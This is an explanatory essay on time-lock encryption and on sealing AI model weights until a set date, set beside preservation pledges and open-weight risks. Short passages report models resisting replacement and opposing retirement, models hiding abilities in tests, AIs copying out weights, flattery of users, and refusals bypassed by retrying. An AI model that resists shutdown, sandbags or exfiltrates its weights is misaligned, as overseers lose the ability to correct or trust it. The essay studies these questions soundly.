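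An attacker can also read data slightly early without learning *s*, by controlling one node and knocking enough of the others offline that the network can't complete a signature without it. The remaining nodes send their parts of the signature to the attacker, who completes it and delays publishing it. The advantage lasts only as long as the attack, but that may be long enough to exploit a sealed bid.

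### One calculation opens every lock

drand's public key is *P* = *sG*, and it has been public since the chain began. Anyone who could work out *s* from *P* would hold the key to every round, past and future. A quantum computer could do this with a relative of the method that factors a modulus. Gailly and colleagues acknowledge that such a machine would "completely compromise all encrypted data", and knew of few quantum-resistant replacements for either the signatures or the encryption.

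Puzzles avoid this shared risk if each has its own modulus. Moving the network to stronger cryptography would require a new chain with a new public key, and this would not protect locks that attackers have already copied.

The undisclosed weaknesses that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced may bring this problem closer, because much of the speculation about them concerns elliptic curves. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, took the US National Security Agency's advice as a sign that some of these curves are weak. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's older guidance already favoured the same alternatives. Basis Desk's *Drake Warns of AI Threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum Curves* (2026) reports a claim by Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation that AI had found an attack on Bitcoin's curve and that BLS12-381 was even more exposed.

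Drake's claim matters most here because drand uses BLS12-381, but it is also the least certain. Drake called the estimates "speculative best guesses", and another cryptographer, Jonas Nick, called the evidence that 256-bit curves are broken "very thin". Drake guesses that the security of Bitcoin's curve drops from 128 bits to about 85, which would leave it only slightly harder to break than a 1024-bit modulus. Until someone publishes the details, it would be unwise to rely on drand alone for a secret that has to last for years.

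### Using a blockchain as the clock

A blockchain can serve as a clock that no committee runs. Bitcoin's *miners* compete to add blocks of transactions to a shared record, and each block must include an answer that takes an enormous number of guesses to find. The network adjusts the difficulty so that someone finds an answer about every ten minutes, so 52,596 new blocks take about a year.

The scheme by Liu, Jager and colleagues would use the chain's future blocks as the decryption key. It uses *witness encryption*, in which the creator encrypts data to a mathematical problem and anyone with a solution can decrypt it. The creator doesn't need to know the solution, or even whether one exists. Here the problem is to produce a valid run of 52,596 blocks that follows today's latest block. Nobody can solve it now, but in a year thousands of computers will hold the solution because miners will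 have produced it in the course of ordinary mining.

If the scheme worked, the lock would open within days of the target date, without trustees or a long computation. But Gailly and colleagues point out that it depends on *multilinear maps*, which extend pairings to more than two inputs, and nobody has yet built these securely.

Even with practical witness encryption, an attacker could open the lock early by privately mining a fake run of blocks, since the lock has no way to check which chain the rest of the world is using. Bitcoin's rules lower the mining difficulty when timestamps show blocks arriving slowly, and the attacker would choose the timestamps. After enough adjustments, the fake blocks would take almost no computation to mine.

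The creator could require every block to meet a minimum difficulty. But a long slump in Bitcoin mining might then leave the real chain below the minimum, and the lock would open late or not at all.

*Time-lock encryption* describes a different timing scheme, which Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, outlined in 2013. Miners of a new currency would crack a fixed series of public keys in order. If each key took a month, a creator who wanted a year's delay would encrypt the data to the twelfth unbroken key in the series. To prevent anyone from skipping ahead to that key, the creator could encrypt the data in twelve layers, one for each key.

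This scheme needs no exotic cryptography, but it relies on a key search, which more machines would finish sooner. Bitcoin deals with faster miners by raising the difficulty. Maxwell's currency couldn't easily do the same, because creators have to know the future keys, and hence their sizes, in advance.

### Why deposits don't stop secret collusion

A smart contract could instead pay trustees and punish them for cheating. *Time-lock encryption* works through a design on Ethereum:

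1. The creator pays a fee and names the block at which the data should open.
2. Volunteers each put down a large deposit and provide a public key. The creator encrypts the data so that a threshold of their private keys will open it.
3. If anyone submits a volunteer's private key to the contract before the chosen block, they receive part of that volunteer's deposit and the contract destroys the rest.
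4. After the chosen block, each volunteer submits their own key to get back the deposit and a share of the fee. Anyone who fails to do so loses the deposit.

Step 4 works well because volunteers who disappear lose money, and the contract can check whether they have submitted a key. Step 3 gives anyone who steals or buys a key a reason to expose the volunteer it came from.

However, if volunteers decrypt the file together on their own computers, they leave no record on the blockchain. The creator can't prove that it happened, so the contract can't take anyone's deposit.

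*Time-lock encryption* argues that one wealthy participant could defeat the scheme by posing as most of the volunteers, a trick known as a *Sybil attack*. Fees high enough to attract honest volunteers would also pay the attacker, who could secretly read every file. People mostly lock files that are valuable, so the attacker could probably outbid and outlast honest competitors.

Separate volunteers could also accept bribes. A buyer might set up a second contract that repays the deposit of any volunteer whose key becomes public, so volunteers needn't fear losing it. Or the volunteers could use joint computation, as they would to generate a shared modulus, to decrypt the file without showing one another their keys.

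drand has the same blind spot and no deposits at all. Its defence against a Sybil attack is that existing members decide who may join, and that they ask for experience in running critical infrastructure. For secrecy, the reputation of known organisations may be worth more than a deposit that they would lose only if somebody caught them.

### Puzzles and networks compared

The table compares a squaring puzzle with a drand lock, assuming a threshold of 12 out of 22 nodes.

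| | Squaring puzzle | drand lock |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Depends on the fastest solver and can be wrong by years | Within seconds, while the network is running |
| Who has to be trusted | The creator, to erase the primes | The members, never to let 12 shares come together |
| Cost to open | One fast processor running for the whole delay | About a millisecond of computing, plus a copy of the signature |
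| Lifetime | Until someone factors the modulus | Until the chain closes or someone breaks its curve |
| Who can stop the release | Nobody, but it needs a willing solver | Any 11 nodes, for every lock on the chain at once |
| Damage from a mathematical break | One lock, if each has its own modulus | Every lock on the chain |

For a sealed bid or an embargo of a few weeks, the network is clearly better, because the timing has to be exact and the members are unlikely to disband or fall out in that time. A puzzle makes more sense when the creator doesn't trust any group of organisations and can accept a wide range of opening dates.

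Neither a time-lock puzzle nor the drand network is reliable alone over decades, but a creator can use both. One option is to split the content key between them, just as it can be split between a squaring puzzle and a hash chain. Neither collusion among drand's members nor a fast chip is then enough on its own to open the data early, but the data is lost if drand closes its chain before the release date.

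The other option is to lock two copies of the whole key, one with drand and one with a puzzle, so that opening either lock is enough to read the data. For a 30-day delay, the creator would set the puzzle to take 30 days even on a 2-nanosecond chip. If drand works, everyone can read the file on the thirtieth day. If drand shuts down before then, an FPGA like Cryptophage's can still recover the file in about three years. However, an attacker needs to defeat only the weaker lock.

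## How would a model's weights be sealed until a future date?

No AI developer seems to have time-locked a model's weights so far, though the tools are ready. A developer can encrypt the weights in the ordinary way, then use a time-lock puzzle, a threshold network or both to lock the 32-byte content key within seconds. Developers instead keep old weights in storage they can read, and publish them when they like or not at all.

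### How developers keep old models

Anthropic has made the most detailed promise to preserve model weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), it committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons. Some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, some users value a particular model, and researchers can still learn from old ones. The fourth and most speculative reason is that the models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

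Anthropic retires models because the cost of offering them to the public grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. Storing their weights is cheap by comparison. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights, cites estimates from three chatbots that storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5's weights would cost under $100 a year.

The public normally loses access to a model when it is retired, and requests to Anthropic's retired models fail, according to the company's *Model deprecations*. Claude Opus 3 is an exception. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying users of its chat service, and to others on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Staff also interviewed the model about its retirement and gave it a newsletter after it requested a place to share its reflections.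 Anthropic has not promised to do the same for later models.

Anthropic is storing the weights without a time lock. It can read and run them whenever it wants, and it has set no date on which anyone else will get them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic repeats its pledge in Claude's constitution, a document describing how it wants the model to behave, but only for as long as the company exists. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights if the company closes, until they are safe to release.

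OpenAI's plans are vaguer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-4's weights would go on "a special hard drive" for future historians, according to LatestLY. TIME's *In the Loop When Your Favorite Chatbot Dies* reports that he has also talked of perhaps sharing a copy one day as a "museum artifact".

### A seal that only a richer civilisation could break

Jim Babcock, who posts on the forum LessWrong as jimrandomh, has proposed sealing chatbot conversations that companies would otherwise delete for privacy. Babcock argues that deleting the log of a finished conversation is plausibly equivalent to death from the AI's point of view, and that a benevolent and far more capable AI could one day open a sealed log and continue that existence in some way. Babcock would also seal the weights of models that companies never deploy, and thinks sealing both would give future AI systems less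 reason to misbehave.

The proposal includes three ways to seal the weights. Several organisations could each hold part of the key and agree never to combine the parts. Someone could hide the parts in very hard-to-reach places, such as random spots on the ocean floor. Or decrypting the weights could require a computation that uses a few orders of magnitude more energy than humanity now produces in a decade.

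The energy seal opens when someone can use enough energy to find the key, rather than after a set delay. A plain key search makes a poor time lock because an attacker with many computers can divide the work among them, but that doesn't matter here because dividing the work doesn't reduce the total energy needed. The world uses about 600 exajoules of energy a year, and a good Bitcoin-mining chip uses about 15 trillionths of a joule per guess. A thousand decades of the world's energy would power about 4 × 10^35 guesses, roughly enough to find a 119-bit key. The estimate depends on the chip, just as a puzzle's delay does. With chips a thousand times as efficient, the same search would take only one decade's energy.

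The replies mostly debated the computation needed to open the seal. One reader thought computing power might become more valuable, because a future civilisation could use it to run minds instead of breaking old seals. The response was that humans are probably an inefficient use of resources too, so an AI willing to keep humans alive would probably also spend the computation to open the logs, unless the amount required was set far too high. The reader objected that nobody made humans inefficient on purpose, whereas the seal would be deliberate damage. Someone else preferred to keep all logs readable by people, so that they can check what AI systems have been doing.

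It's also unclear how much a saved log or a saved model would preserve. *Model weight preservation* argues that saving chats would do little for an AI's survival, because far more of its psychology is in the weights. But it also compares weights to DNA. Freezing a person's DNA does not preserve the person, and saving a model's weights may not preserve whatever had moral standing when the model was running.

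### Why set a date?

Some developers might want to preserve a retired model without leaving it usable. Readable weights need guarding for as long as they exist. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 security controls to protect weights from organised criminals and insiders, and estimates that a developer would need six to 12 months to implement them. A sealed copy could be kept in a public library, because neither a thief nor the developer's own staff could run it before the set date.

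Sealing the weights would require the developer to give up a lot. Anthropic keeps its old weights partly so that researchers can study them and the company can bring a model back, and neither would be possible until the seal opened. A seal also wouldn't address objections to retiring a model in the first place. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an essay for the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) reports that many older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement.

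A developer might instead use a time lock to commit itself to a public release. In August 2025, Elon Musk said that his company xAI would open-source its Grok 3 model in about six months (Alomar, *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk*, 2025). Near the end of that period, he answered "Yes" when asked whether the release would happen, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). The model was apparently still unreleased a year after the promise, according to *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion. If xAI had published the encrypted weights in August 2025 under a six-month lock, it could not have withheld them later.

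Users of GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026, have also demanded its weights, in a petition called *Open Source GPT-4o*. A delay might make developers more willing to agree. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* explains that publishing even a retired model's weights would give away trade secrets, but those secrets lose value as competitors catch up.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that American developers release capable models on a predictable schedule in exchange for antitrust law that lets them cooperate on security. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. A time lock could enforce the schedule but not the evaluation requirement, because it would open no matter what evaluators found after the weights were sealed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) opposes any commitment to release weights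 regardless of the risks, which would rule out time-locking a model that might turn out to be dangerous.

### Locks that come close

Companies already encrypt weights and release the key after checking hardware rather than the date. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes Weight Custody Manifest, a standard for this from OPAQUE, a company that runs AI inside protected hardware. A developer gives a customer encrypted weights. The customer's machine has to prove which chips and software it uses, and a *key broker* sends it the content key only if they match conditions the developer has signed.

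The broker acts as a trustee and could in principle also refuse to send the key before a certain date. But the standard is meant to protect the developer from its customers. A time lock must also restrict the developer, which under this standard keeps a readable copy of the weights and can withdraw access later.

Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI work, time-locks what it calls weights, but these are scores that participants give each other's work, not the numbers inside a model. The same tool works on any data, according to Bittensor's *Timelock*. The tool encrypts the data on the user's own computer to a future drand round, and even the user can't decrypt it before that round.

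*How to Incentivize Data-Driven Collaboration Among Competing Parties* (2016) uses time-lock puzzles to control the order in which people get results. Competitors pool their data for a joint calculation, and each receives its result inside a puzzle that takes longer to solve than the previous party's. An AI developer could similarly stagger access to a model by giving a few safety researchers a four-year puzzle and the public a five-year one. But any of the researchers could leak the model a year early.

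### What goes into the bundle

Weights are useless without the means to run them. *Model weight preservation* assumes that a promise to keep weights also covers the model's architecture and the code that runs it. A bundle meant for strangers several years from now needs at least:

- **The weights.** A trillion of them at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes.
- **The architecture.** This describes the model's layers, their sizes and the order of the calculations.
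- **The tokenizer.** This program turns text into numbered pieces before the model processes it, and turns the model's output back into text.
- **The inference code.** This does the calculations. The bundle should include every software library it needs, plus a slow, simple version that doesn't depend on a particular make of chip.
- **Instructions and samples.** These cover the usual settings, the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's, and some prompts with the model's answers.

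The samples let readers check that they have set the model up correctly, though the model's answers may not match the samples exactly because different chips round numbers slightly differently. Outsiders can also save their own samples while the model is still in service and later use them to check that the developer sealed that model and not a weaker one. They can run this check only after the lock opens, when it is too late to demand the right file.

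### Sealing it step by step

Once the bundle is complete, the developer can seal it as follows:

1. **Fingerprint the bundle.** Split it into 2,000 pieces of a gigabyte each, hash every piece, then hash the list of hashes. The final hash is a 32-byte fingerprint of the whole bundle. Publishing it commits the developer to this exact version.
2. **Encrypt the bundle.** Use a fresh 256-bit content key and a well-tested cipher. At 2 gigabytes a second, this takes about 17 minutes. Hash the encrypted pieces too, so that anyone storing a copy can find and replace a damaged piece without being able to read it.
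3. **Lock the content key.** Use a puzzle, a network or both, and publish a proof that the puzzle will open after the stated number of squarings.
4. **Rehearse the opening.** Decrypt the stored file with the content key, compare it with the fingerprint and run the model. Then use the same software to make a one-hour lock and open it the slow way. Nobody can repair a mistake after step 6.
5. **Spread the copies.** Sending 2 terabytes over a gigabit connection takes about four and a half hours. At $100 a year each, ten copies would cost $5,000 for five years. The puzzle's numbers and the locked key fit on a sheet of paper, and losing them would be as bad as losing the weights.
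6. **Destroy the secrets.** Erase the two primes, anything calculated from them that would open the lock, the content key, and any random numbers used for the network lock. If the aim is to put the model out of use, erase every readable copy of the weights as well.

The fingerprint would also let someone who was offered stolen weights check that they were genuine. The developer can avoid this by publishing only a hash of the encrypted file and a hash of the content key, which together still determine what the file will decrypt to.

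To make step 6 easier, the developer can generate the secrets and encrypt the bundle on a single computer with no network connection, then shred its drives in front of witnesses. The witnesses still can't tell whether someone copied the primes beforehand.

### A five-year puzzle

Suppose the developer wants the weights to stay closed for five years and expects the fastest solver to match the FPGA that solved LCS35, at about 15 million squarings a second. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so the puzzle needs

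t = 15 million × 158 million ≈ 2.4 × 10^15 squarings

How long this puzzle lasts depends on who tries to open it:

| Solver | Squarings per second | Time to open |
|---|---|---|
| One core of an ordinary PC | 760,000 | 99 years |
| FPGA | 15 million | 5 years |
| Chip ten times as fast as the FPGA | 150 million | 6 months |
| Chip that takes 2 nanoseconds per squaring | 500 million | 55 days |

These speeds are for a 2048-bit modulus. A five-year lock made now would open after 2030, so a 3072-bit modulus would be a better choice, and the developer would need new speed estimates for it.

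The developer could choose *t* so that the 2-nanosecond chip would need five years to solve the puzzle. The FPGA would then need 167 years and the PC about 3,300, so the weights would in effect be lost if nobody built the chip. The companies with the most reason to open a rival's model early also have the money to build such a chip. Large AI developers already design their own chips, so a developer that sealed its weights might be able to open them before anyone else.

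Somebody also has to run the squarings. At the 2019 price of $1.65 an hour for a rented FPGA, five years of them would cost about $72,000. That is a small expense for an AI company but a large one for a volunteer, so the developer could put up the money in advance through a smart contract that pays whoever delivers the solution, as in the scheme that *Protect now, reveal later* describes.

### Adding a threshold network

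A network can set the date precisely, so the developer might split the content key between the puzzle and drand, which makes both necessary, or lock the whole key both ways, which makes either one enough. For a lock made in early December 2026, five years is about 52.6 million drand rounds away. The table shows when the first solver could read the weights in each case, with the puzzle still set to 2.4 × 10^15 squarings:

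| Situation | Puzzle alone | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network works, fastest solver has the FPGA | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Network works, someone has a chip ten times as fast | 6 months | 5 years | 6 months |
| Network works, solvers have only PCs | 99 years | 99 years | 5 years |
| Members collude, fastest solver has the FPGA | 5 years | 5 years | At once |
| Members collude and have the faster chip | 6 months | 6 months | At once |
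| Network closes early, fastest solver has the FPGA | 5 years | Never | 5 years |

If readers must open both locks, the puzzle only has to delay network members who collude, so the developer can make it shorter. With 1.2 × 10^14 squarings, a PC that starts on the first day will finish just as drand publishes its half of the key. The FPGA needs only three months, at a cost of about $3,700, so colluding members who use one could read the weights then instead of after five years.

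The remaining risk is that the network shuts down. drand has already retired one chain that people could use for time locks. A developer could reduce this risk by splitting the key into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it. The developer would lock one share with the puzzle, lock another with drand, and give the third to a group of trustees, such as national libraries, that promise to publish it on the date.

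If drand and the libraries both publish their shares on time, the weights open on schedule and nobody has to solve the puzzle. If either fails to publish, the other's share and the puzzle are enough. Someone who solves the puzzle early with a fast chip gets only one share, which is too few to open the weights. But the puzzle no longer protects against collusion, because drand members working with the libraries could open the weights immediately.

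A quantum computer could break both the puzzle and the network. A hash chain relies on neither factoring nor elliptic curves, and a large AI developer owns enough processors to compute a long one. Five years is 1,826 days, so 1,826 processors that each compute a one-day segment could create a five-year lock in a day. For the lock to last five years against a solver whose hardware is ten times as fast, the developer would need ten times as many processors or ten days. The published hash-chain puzzle would take up less than 60 kilobytes.

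### Copies outside the seal

Encrypting the weights doesn't prove that no unencrypted copies exist. Copying a file leaves no trace in the original, so a developer that kept the unencrypted weights on a spare drive would publish the same encrypted file, fingerprint and proofs as one that had erased them.

How much extra copies of the weights matter depends on the purpose of the seal. If a developer wants to commit itself to a public release, they do no harm, and it can keep selling access to the model until the date. If it wants to put the model out of use, a single forgotten backup defeats that purpose.

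Copies of a model that has been in service probably exist in many places. The servers that ran it held copies, often compressed, and engineers may have kept earlier versions from training or versions adapted for particular customers. Other companies may also have copies. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for Claude models on some of their platforms, according to *Model deprecations*, so a model may still be running there after Anthropic has withdrawn it. Anyone who stole the weights before they were sealed would also still have them.

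An inspector can check that a drive is empty by filling it with fresh random data and then asking for a hash of everything on it. A drive that still held the weights wouldn't have room for all the random data. But the test can't detect weights on a drive that the inspector doesn't know about. Even a developer that had erased every copy of the weights could train a very similar model with the same data and code.

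Hardware checks could provide better evidence if a developer used them from the start. If the weights had been encrypted since the end of training, and a key broker had released the key only to machines that passed its checks, the broker's records would list every machine that had been able to read the weights. An inspector could then visit each one. The records could still miss a copy because, as Help Net Security points out, a valid signature doesn't show whether the key behind it was authorised or had been extracted from the hardware by an attacker.

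## What happens if sealed weights open too early, too late or never?

In the five-year example, a chip that takes 2 nanoseconds per squaring would open the puzzle in 55 days. Its owner could then run the model in secret for almost five years before anyone with an FPGA finished the puzzle. Fabrot kept quiet while working on LCS35, and a company that had opened a rival's model would have even more reason to. It could copy the design, train its own models on the output, or use abilities that the rival restricts.

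Those restrictions work only while the developer runs the model itself. It can then watch for misuse, filter out dangerous requests and ban users, but it has no such control over someone who holds the weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests adds little protection. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and that the testers got past this by trying again a few times.

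If someone secretly opens the weights early, defenders don't know they have anything to prepare for, whereas an ordinary open release lets them download the model the same day as attackers and see what attackers could do with it.

### Weights that nobody can call back

Open weights come with "no undo button", as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) puts it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which runs on the company's own servers. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

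Once a developer publishes weights sealed in a time-lock puzzle, it can't undo the release, even though most people won't be able to read the weights for years. It has to judge the model's dangers before sealing, and it can be wrong. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model had proved so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In its own description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says this ability "developed faster than we expected".

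A sealed model could become more dangerous after it is opened, because whoever opens it in five years can train it further with methods that didn't exist when the developer tested it. GLM-5.3, for example, has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, and further training alone more than doubled the scores on tests of exploiting flaws.

Z.ai could postpone its release because it still controlled the weights. A developer that discovers a danger after publishing a puzzle can't postpone the release, but it can warn people and, if it kept a readable copy, use the model to look for flaws that need fixing. It can also ask everyone who stores the encrypted file to delete it, but the release can still go ahead if one copy remains.

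### Trustees who can refuse

Trustees can still stop a release. Suppose the developer splits the content key among eight national libraries, any five of which can rebuild it. If four of them erase their shares, every copy of the weights stays encrypted. The members of drand can't single out one release to block in this way.

The same four libraries could also refuse because a government had threatened them, or because the developer had changed its mind and asked them to. The public might not be able to tell a refusal on safety grounds from a broken promise, especially if publishing the evidence would be dangerous.

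The analyst firm RedMonk found that the wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights has been growing, and that the reasons have shifted from safety reviews towards business decisions. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, took 96 days for Llama 3.1 and never published those of Behemoth. If the weights were sealed in a time-lock puzzle, the developer couldn't postpone their opening for either safety or business reasons.

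A lower threshold makes refusal harder. If three shares are enough to rebuild the key, six libraries have to refuse. The libraries could also agree in advance on the grounds for refusing, such as a failed test by independent evaluators. Özcan and colleagues want decisions about open weights to rest on demonstrated safety. Under that rule, the libraries would release nothing until the evaluators approved, and the developer would be promising a review on a certain date instead of a release.

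### How long a sealed model keeps its edge

The harm from opening sealed weights too early depends partly on which models people can already download. The best open-weight models trail the best *closed* models, which companies offer only as a service. Several groups have measured the gap.

The researcher Sebastian Raschka scores all models on one fixed index, then looks up when a closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

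Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research group's own estimates for general ability and hacking. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

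| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, on 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, for GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, for GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
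| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with secret questions | 8 to 10 months |

The secret questions may give the fairer comparison, because developers can't train their models on them. For hacking, the result from CAISI, the US government's testing centre, matches the lower end of AISI's range. Both found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier.

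If the lag stays anywhere in this range, freely downloadable models will match a leading model sealed today within a year, so most of the harm from early opening would come in that first year. If someone opened a five-year lock after 55 days, they would have a model better than any available for download. After four years, the model would be long outdated. The lag could change, though. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for hacking through most of 2025 and is uncertain whether it will keep changing.

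### An old model can still be dangerous

A model can still be dangerous after newer models surpass it. If it can help someone make a biological weapon in 2026, anyone with its weights can get the same help in 2031. Waiting reduces the danger only if defences improve in the meantime, or if people can get the same help elsewhere by then, so that one more source makes little difference.

The lag figures don't show whether the same help will be available elsewhere, because they mostly average over many skills, and developers leave some skills out on purpose. Moonshot, for example, removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The published version solves 81% of the problems in one cybersecurity test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. If most developers did this, an older model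 trained on everything could remain the best free source of a dangerous skill long after newer models had surpassed it overall.

The type of danger matters too. @IT reports the argument that biological and nuclear weapons face far higher practical barriers than software attacks, so a model's advice is a smaller part of what an attacker needs. Software attacks need little besides the model and a computer. But defenders can fix a software flaw everywhere once they know about it, and AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare.

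Defenders don't always finish patching in time. Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before the updated browser reaches users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn these fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A longer delay before the model's release would have closed the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it only if the developers had used the time to deliver fixes faster.

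### Giving defenders a head start

A delay may be more useful if defenders have the model and attackers don't. Z.ai spent its two-week delay testing GLM-5.3 with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Software companies take about 63 days on average to fix a flaw, so two weeks would be too short for most of them to act on what the partners found.

That average comes from an industry report used by Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, who treat the length of the delay as a move in a game. A developer chooses how many weeks defenders will have a new model while attackers have only the previous one. The two sides then race over each flaw:

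- The attacker has to find the flaw and build a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of it.
- The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then take another nine weeks to install it.

Each side makes one attempt a week at its current step, and the chance of success depends on the AI model it uses. The average number of weeks a step takes is 1 divided by that chance. With Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first gave only to selected partners, the estimated weekly chances are 0.31 for finding a flaw and 0.26 for building an exploit. An attacker using it therefore needs an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks to do both.

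The table shows the same calculation for each side, using either Mythos or the model before it, Claude Opus 4.6. The full game also lets the attacker work out the flaw from a published patch, a shortcut the table leaves out.

| Who has Mythos | Attacker is ready after | Defender ships a patch after | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
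| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |
| Only the attacker | 7.1 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 6.1 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds both up but helps the attacker more, because the defender has more steps to complete. Landolt and colleagues don't consider the scenario in the last row, a secret early opening. By these estimates, it would be the worst case for defenders.

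In the full game, with two flaws at a time, the developer did best by giving defenders a 24-week head start. The frequency of attacks was then 0.27, compared with 0.34 when Mythos was released to everyone at once. With only one flaw, the best head start was 12 weeks. When the researchers varied the estimated chances at random, some head start was best in 80% to 95% of cases.

The number of weeks is much less certain than the general result. The researchers had no data on what a delay costs a developer, so they tried a range of values and picked one. GPT-5.1 estimated the chances of success from the results of hacking tests, in the roles of five kinds of security expert. The game also assumes that defenders can see how far attackers have got, and that nobody leaks the new model during the head start.

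Anthropic did something similar. Mozilla, one of the partners with early access to Mythos, used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release. But a developer can't vet every defender. @IT describes an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. The company asked leading closed models for help, but their safety rules blocked the requests, so it defended itself with one of Z.ai's open-weight GLM models.

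A time lock alone doesn't give defenders a head start, because it keeps the model from everyone. To provide one, the developer would have to publish the sealed weights and also run the model for defenders until the lock opened. The lock would then prevent the developer from keeping the model for favoured partners indefinitely, but also from giving defenders more time if they needed it.

### Should a developer destroy some weights instead?

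The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a developer should be free to destroy weights that turn out to be very dangerous. In *On model weight preservation* (2025), he acknowledges a considerable case for Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of every model it has released, but thinks the company should not have made that promise.

Häggström argues that no developer should promise to keep the weights of all its models, because one could plausibly turn out to be too dangerous to keep. Safety tests may not reveal the danger, since a capable model may hide its abilities during them, and people have often discovered new abilities months after a model's release. If Anthropic learned that a model already in use could help build biological weapons, or improve itself, it would need to shut the model down quickly. Even keeping the weights might be reckless, because a thief could steal them or an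 AI system could copy them out.

Häggström also rejects one of Anthropic's reasons for the promise, which is that models may behave dangerously if they expect to be shut down for good. Häggström argues that if people have to choose a policy to avoid provoking an AI, they should never have deployed it.

The essay *Model weight preservation* calls the worry about dangerous weights "fairly compelling". It considers the reply that an unbreakable promise would make it easier to strike deals with AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, but doubts that anyone would believe such a promise. It expects a promise with safety exceptions to be more credible.

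A published puzzle would make an unconditional promise believable because the developer could no longer break it. But it would also remove the safety exceptions favoured in the essay, and nobody could destroy the weights if Häggström's scenario came true.

A developer could instead seal the weights but keep the encrypted file in its own secure storage. A thief or an AI system that smuggled out a copy could not run the model until the lock opened. If the model proved too dangerous, the developer could destroy the file, though this would work only if nobody had taken a copy. The public would still have to trust the developer not to destroy it for some other reason, as it does now.

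A reader of Häggström's essay suggested keeping a dangerous model offline in a high-security facility, where researchers could study what had gone wrong, and deleting it on a set date. This is the reverse of a time lock. Encryption can't enforce the deletion, because anyone who could read the weights may have copied them. The plan therefore depends on the facility's guards to prevent copying.

### A lock that nobody opens

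A puzzle may fail because nobody works on it. Fabrot started LCS35 in 2015, 16 years after Rivest published it. A sealed model also becomes less worth opening over time. The five-year puzzle would cost about $72,000 to solve on rented hardware, and if open-weight models keep improving, the solver could probably download a better model for free before finishing. Competitors would lose interest first, leaving historians, researchers and devoted users to pay.

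Even if the developer sets the money aside in a smart contract at the start, prices may rise, or the blockchain that holds it may shut down.

Someone also has to look after the encrypted file. Suppose each copy has a 5% chance of being lost in any year, independently of the others. If the developer makes ten copies and nobody checks them, there is about a 9% chance that all ten will be gone after thirty years. Three copies are much safer if someone checks them once a year and replaces any that are missing. All three would then have to disappear in the same year, which has about a 0.4% chance of happening over thirty years. Copies in one company's data centres don't fail independently, though, because the company could go bankrupt or delete them all by mistake.

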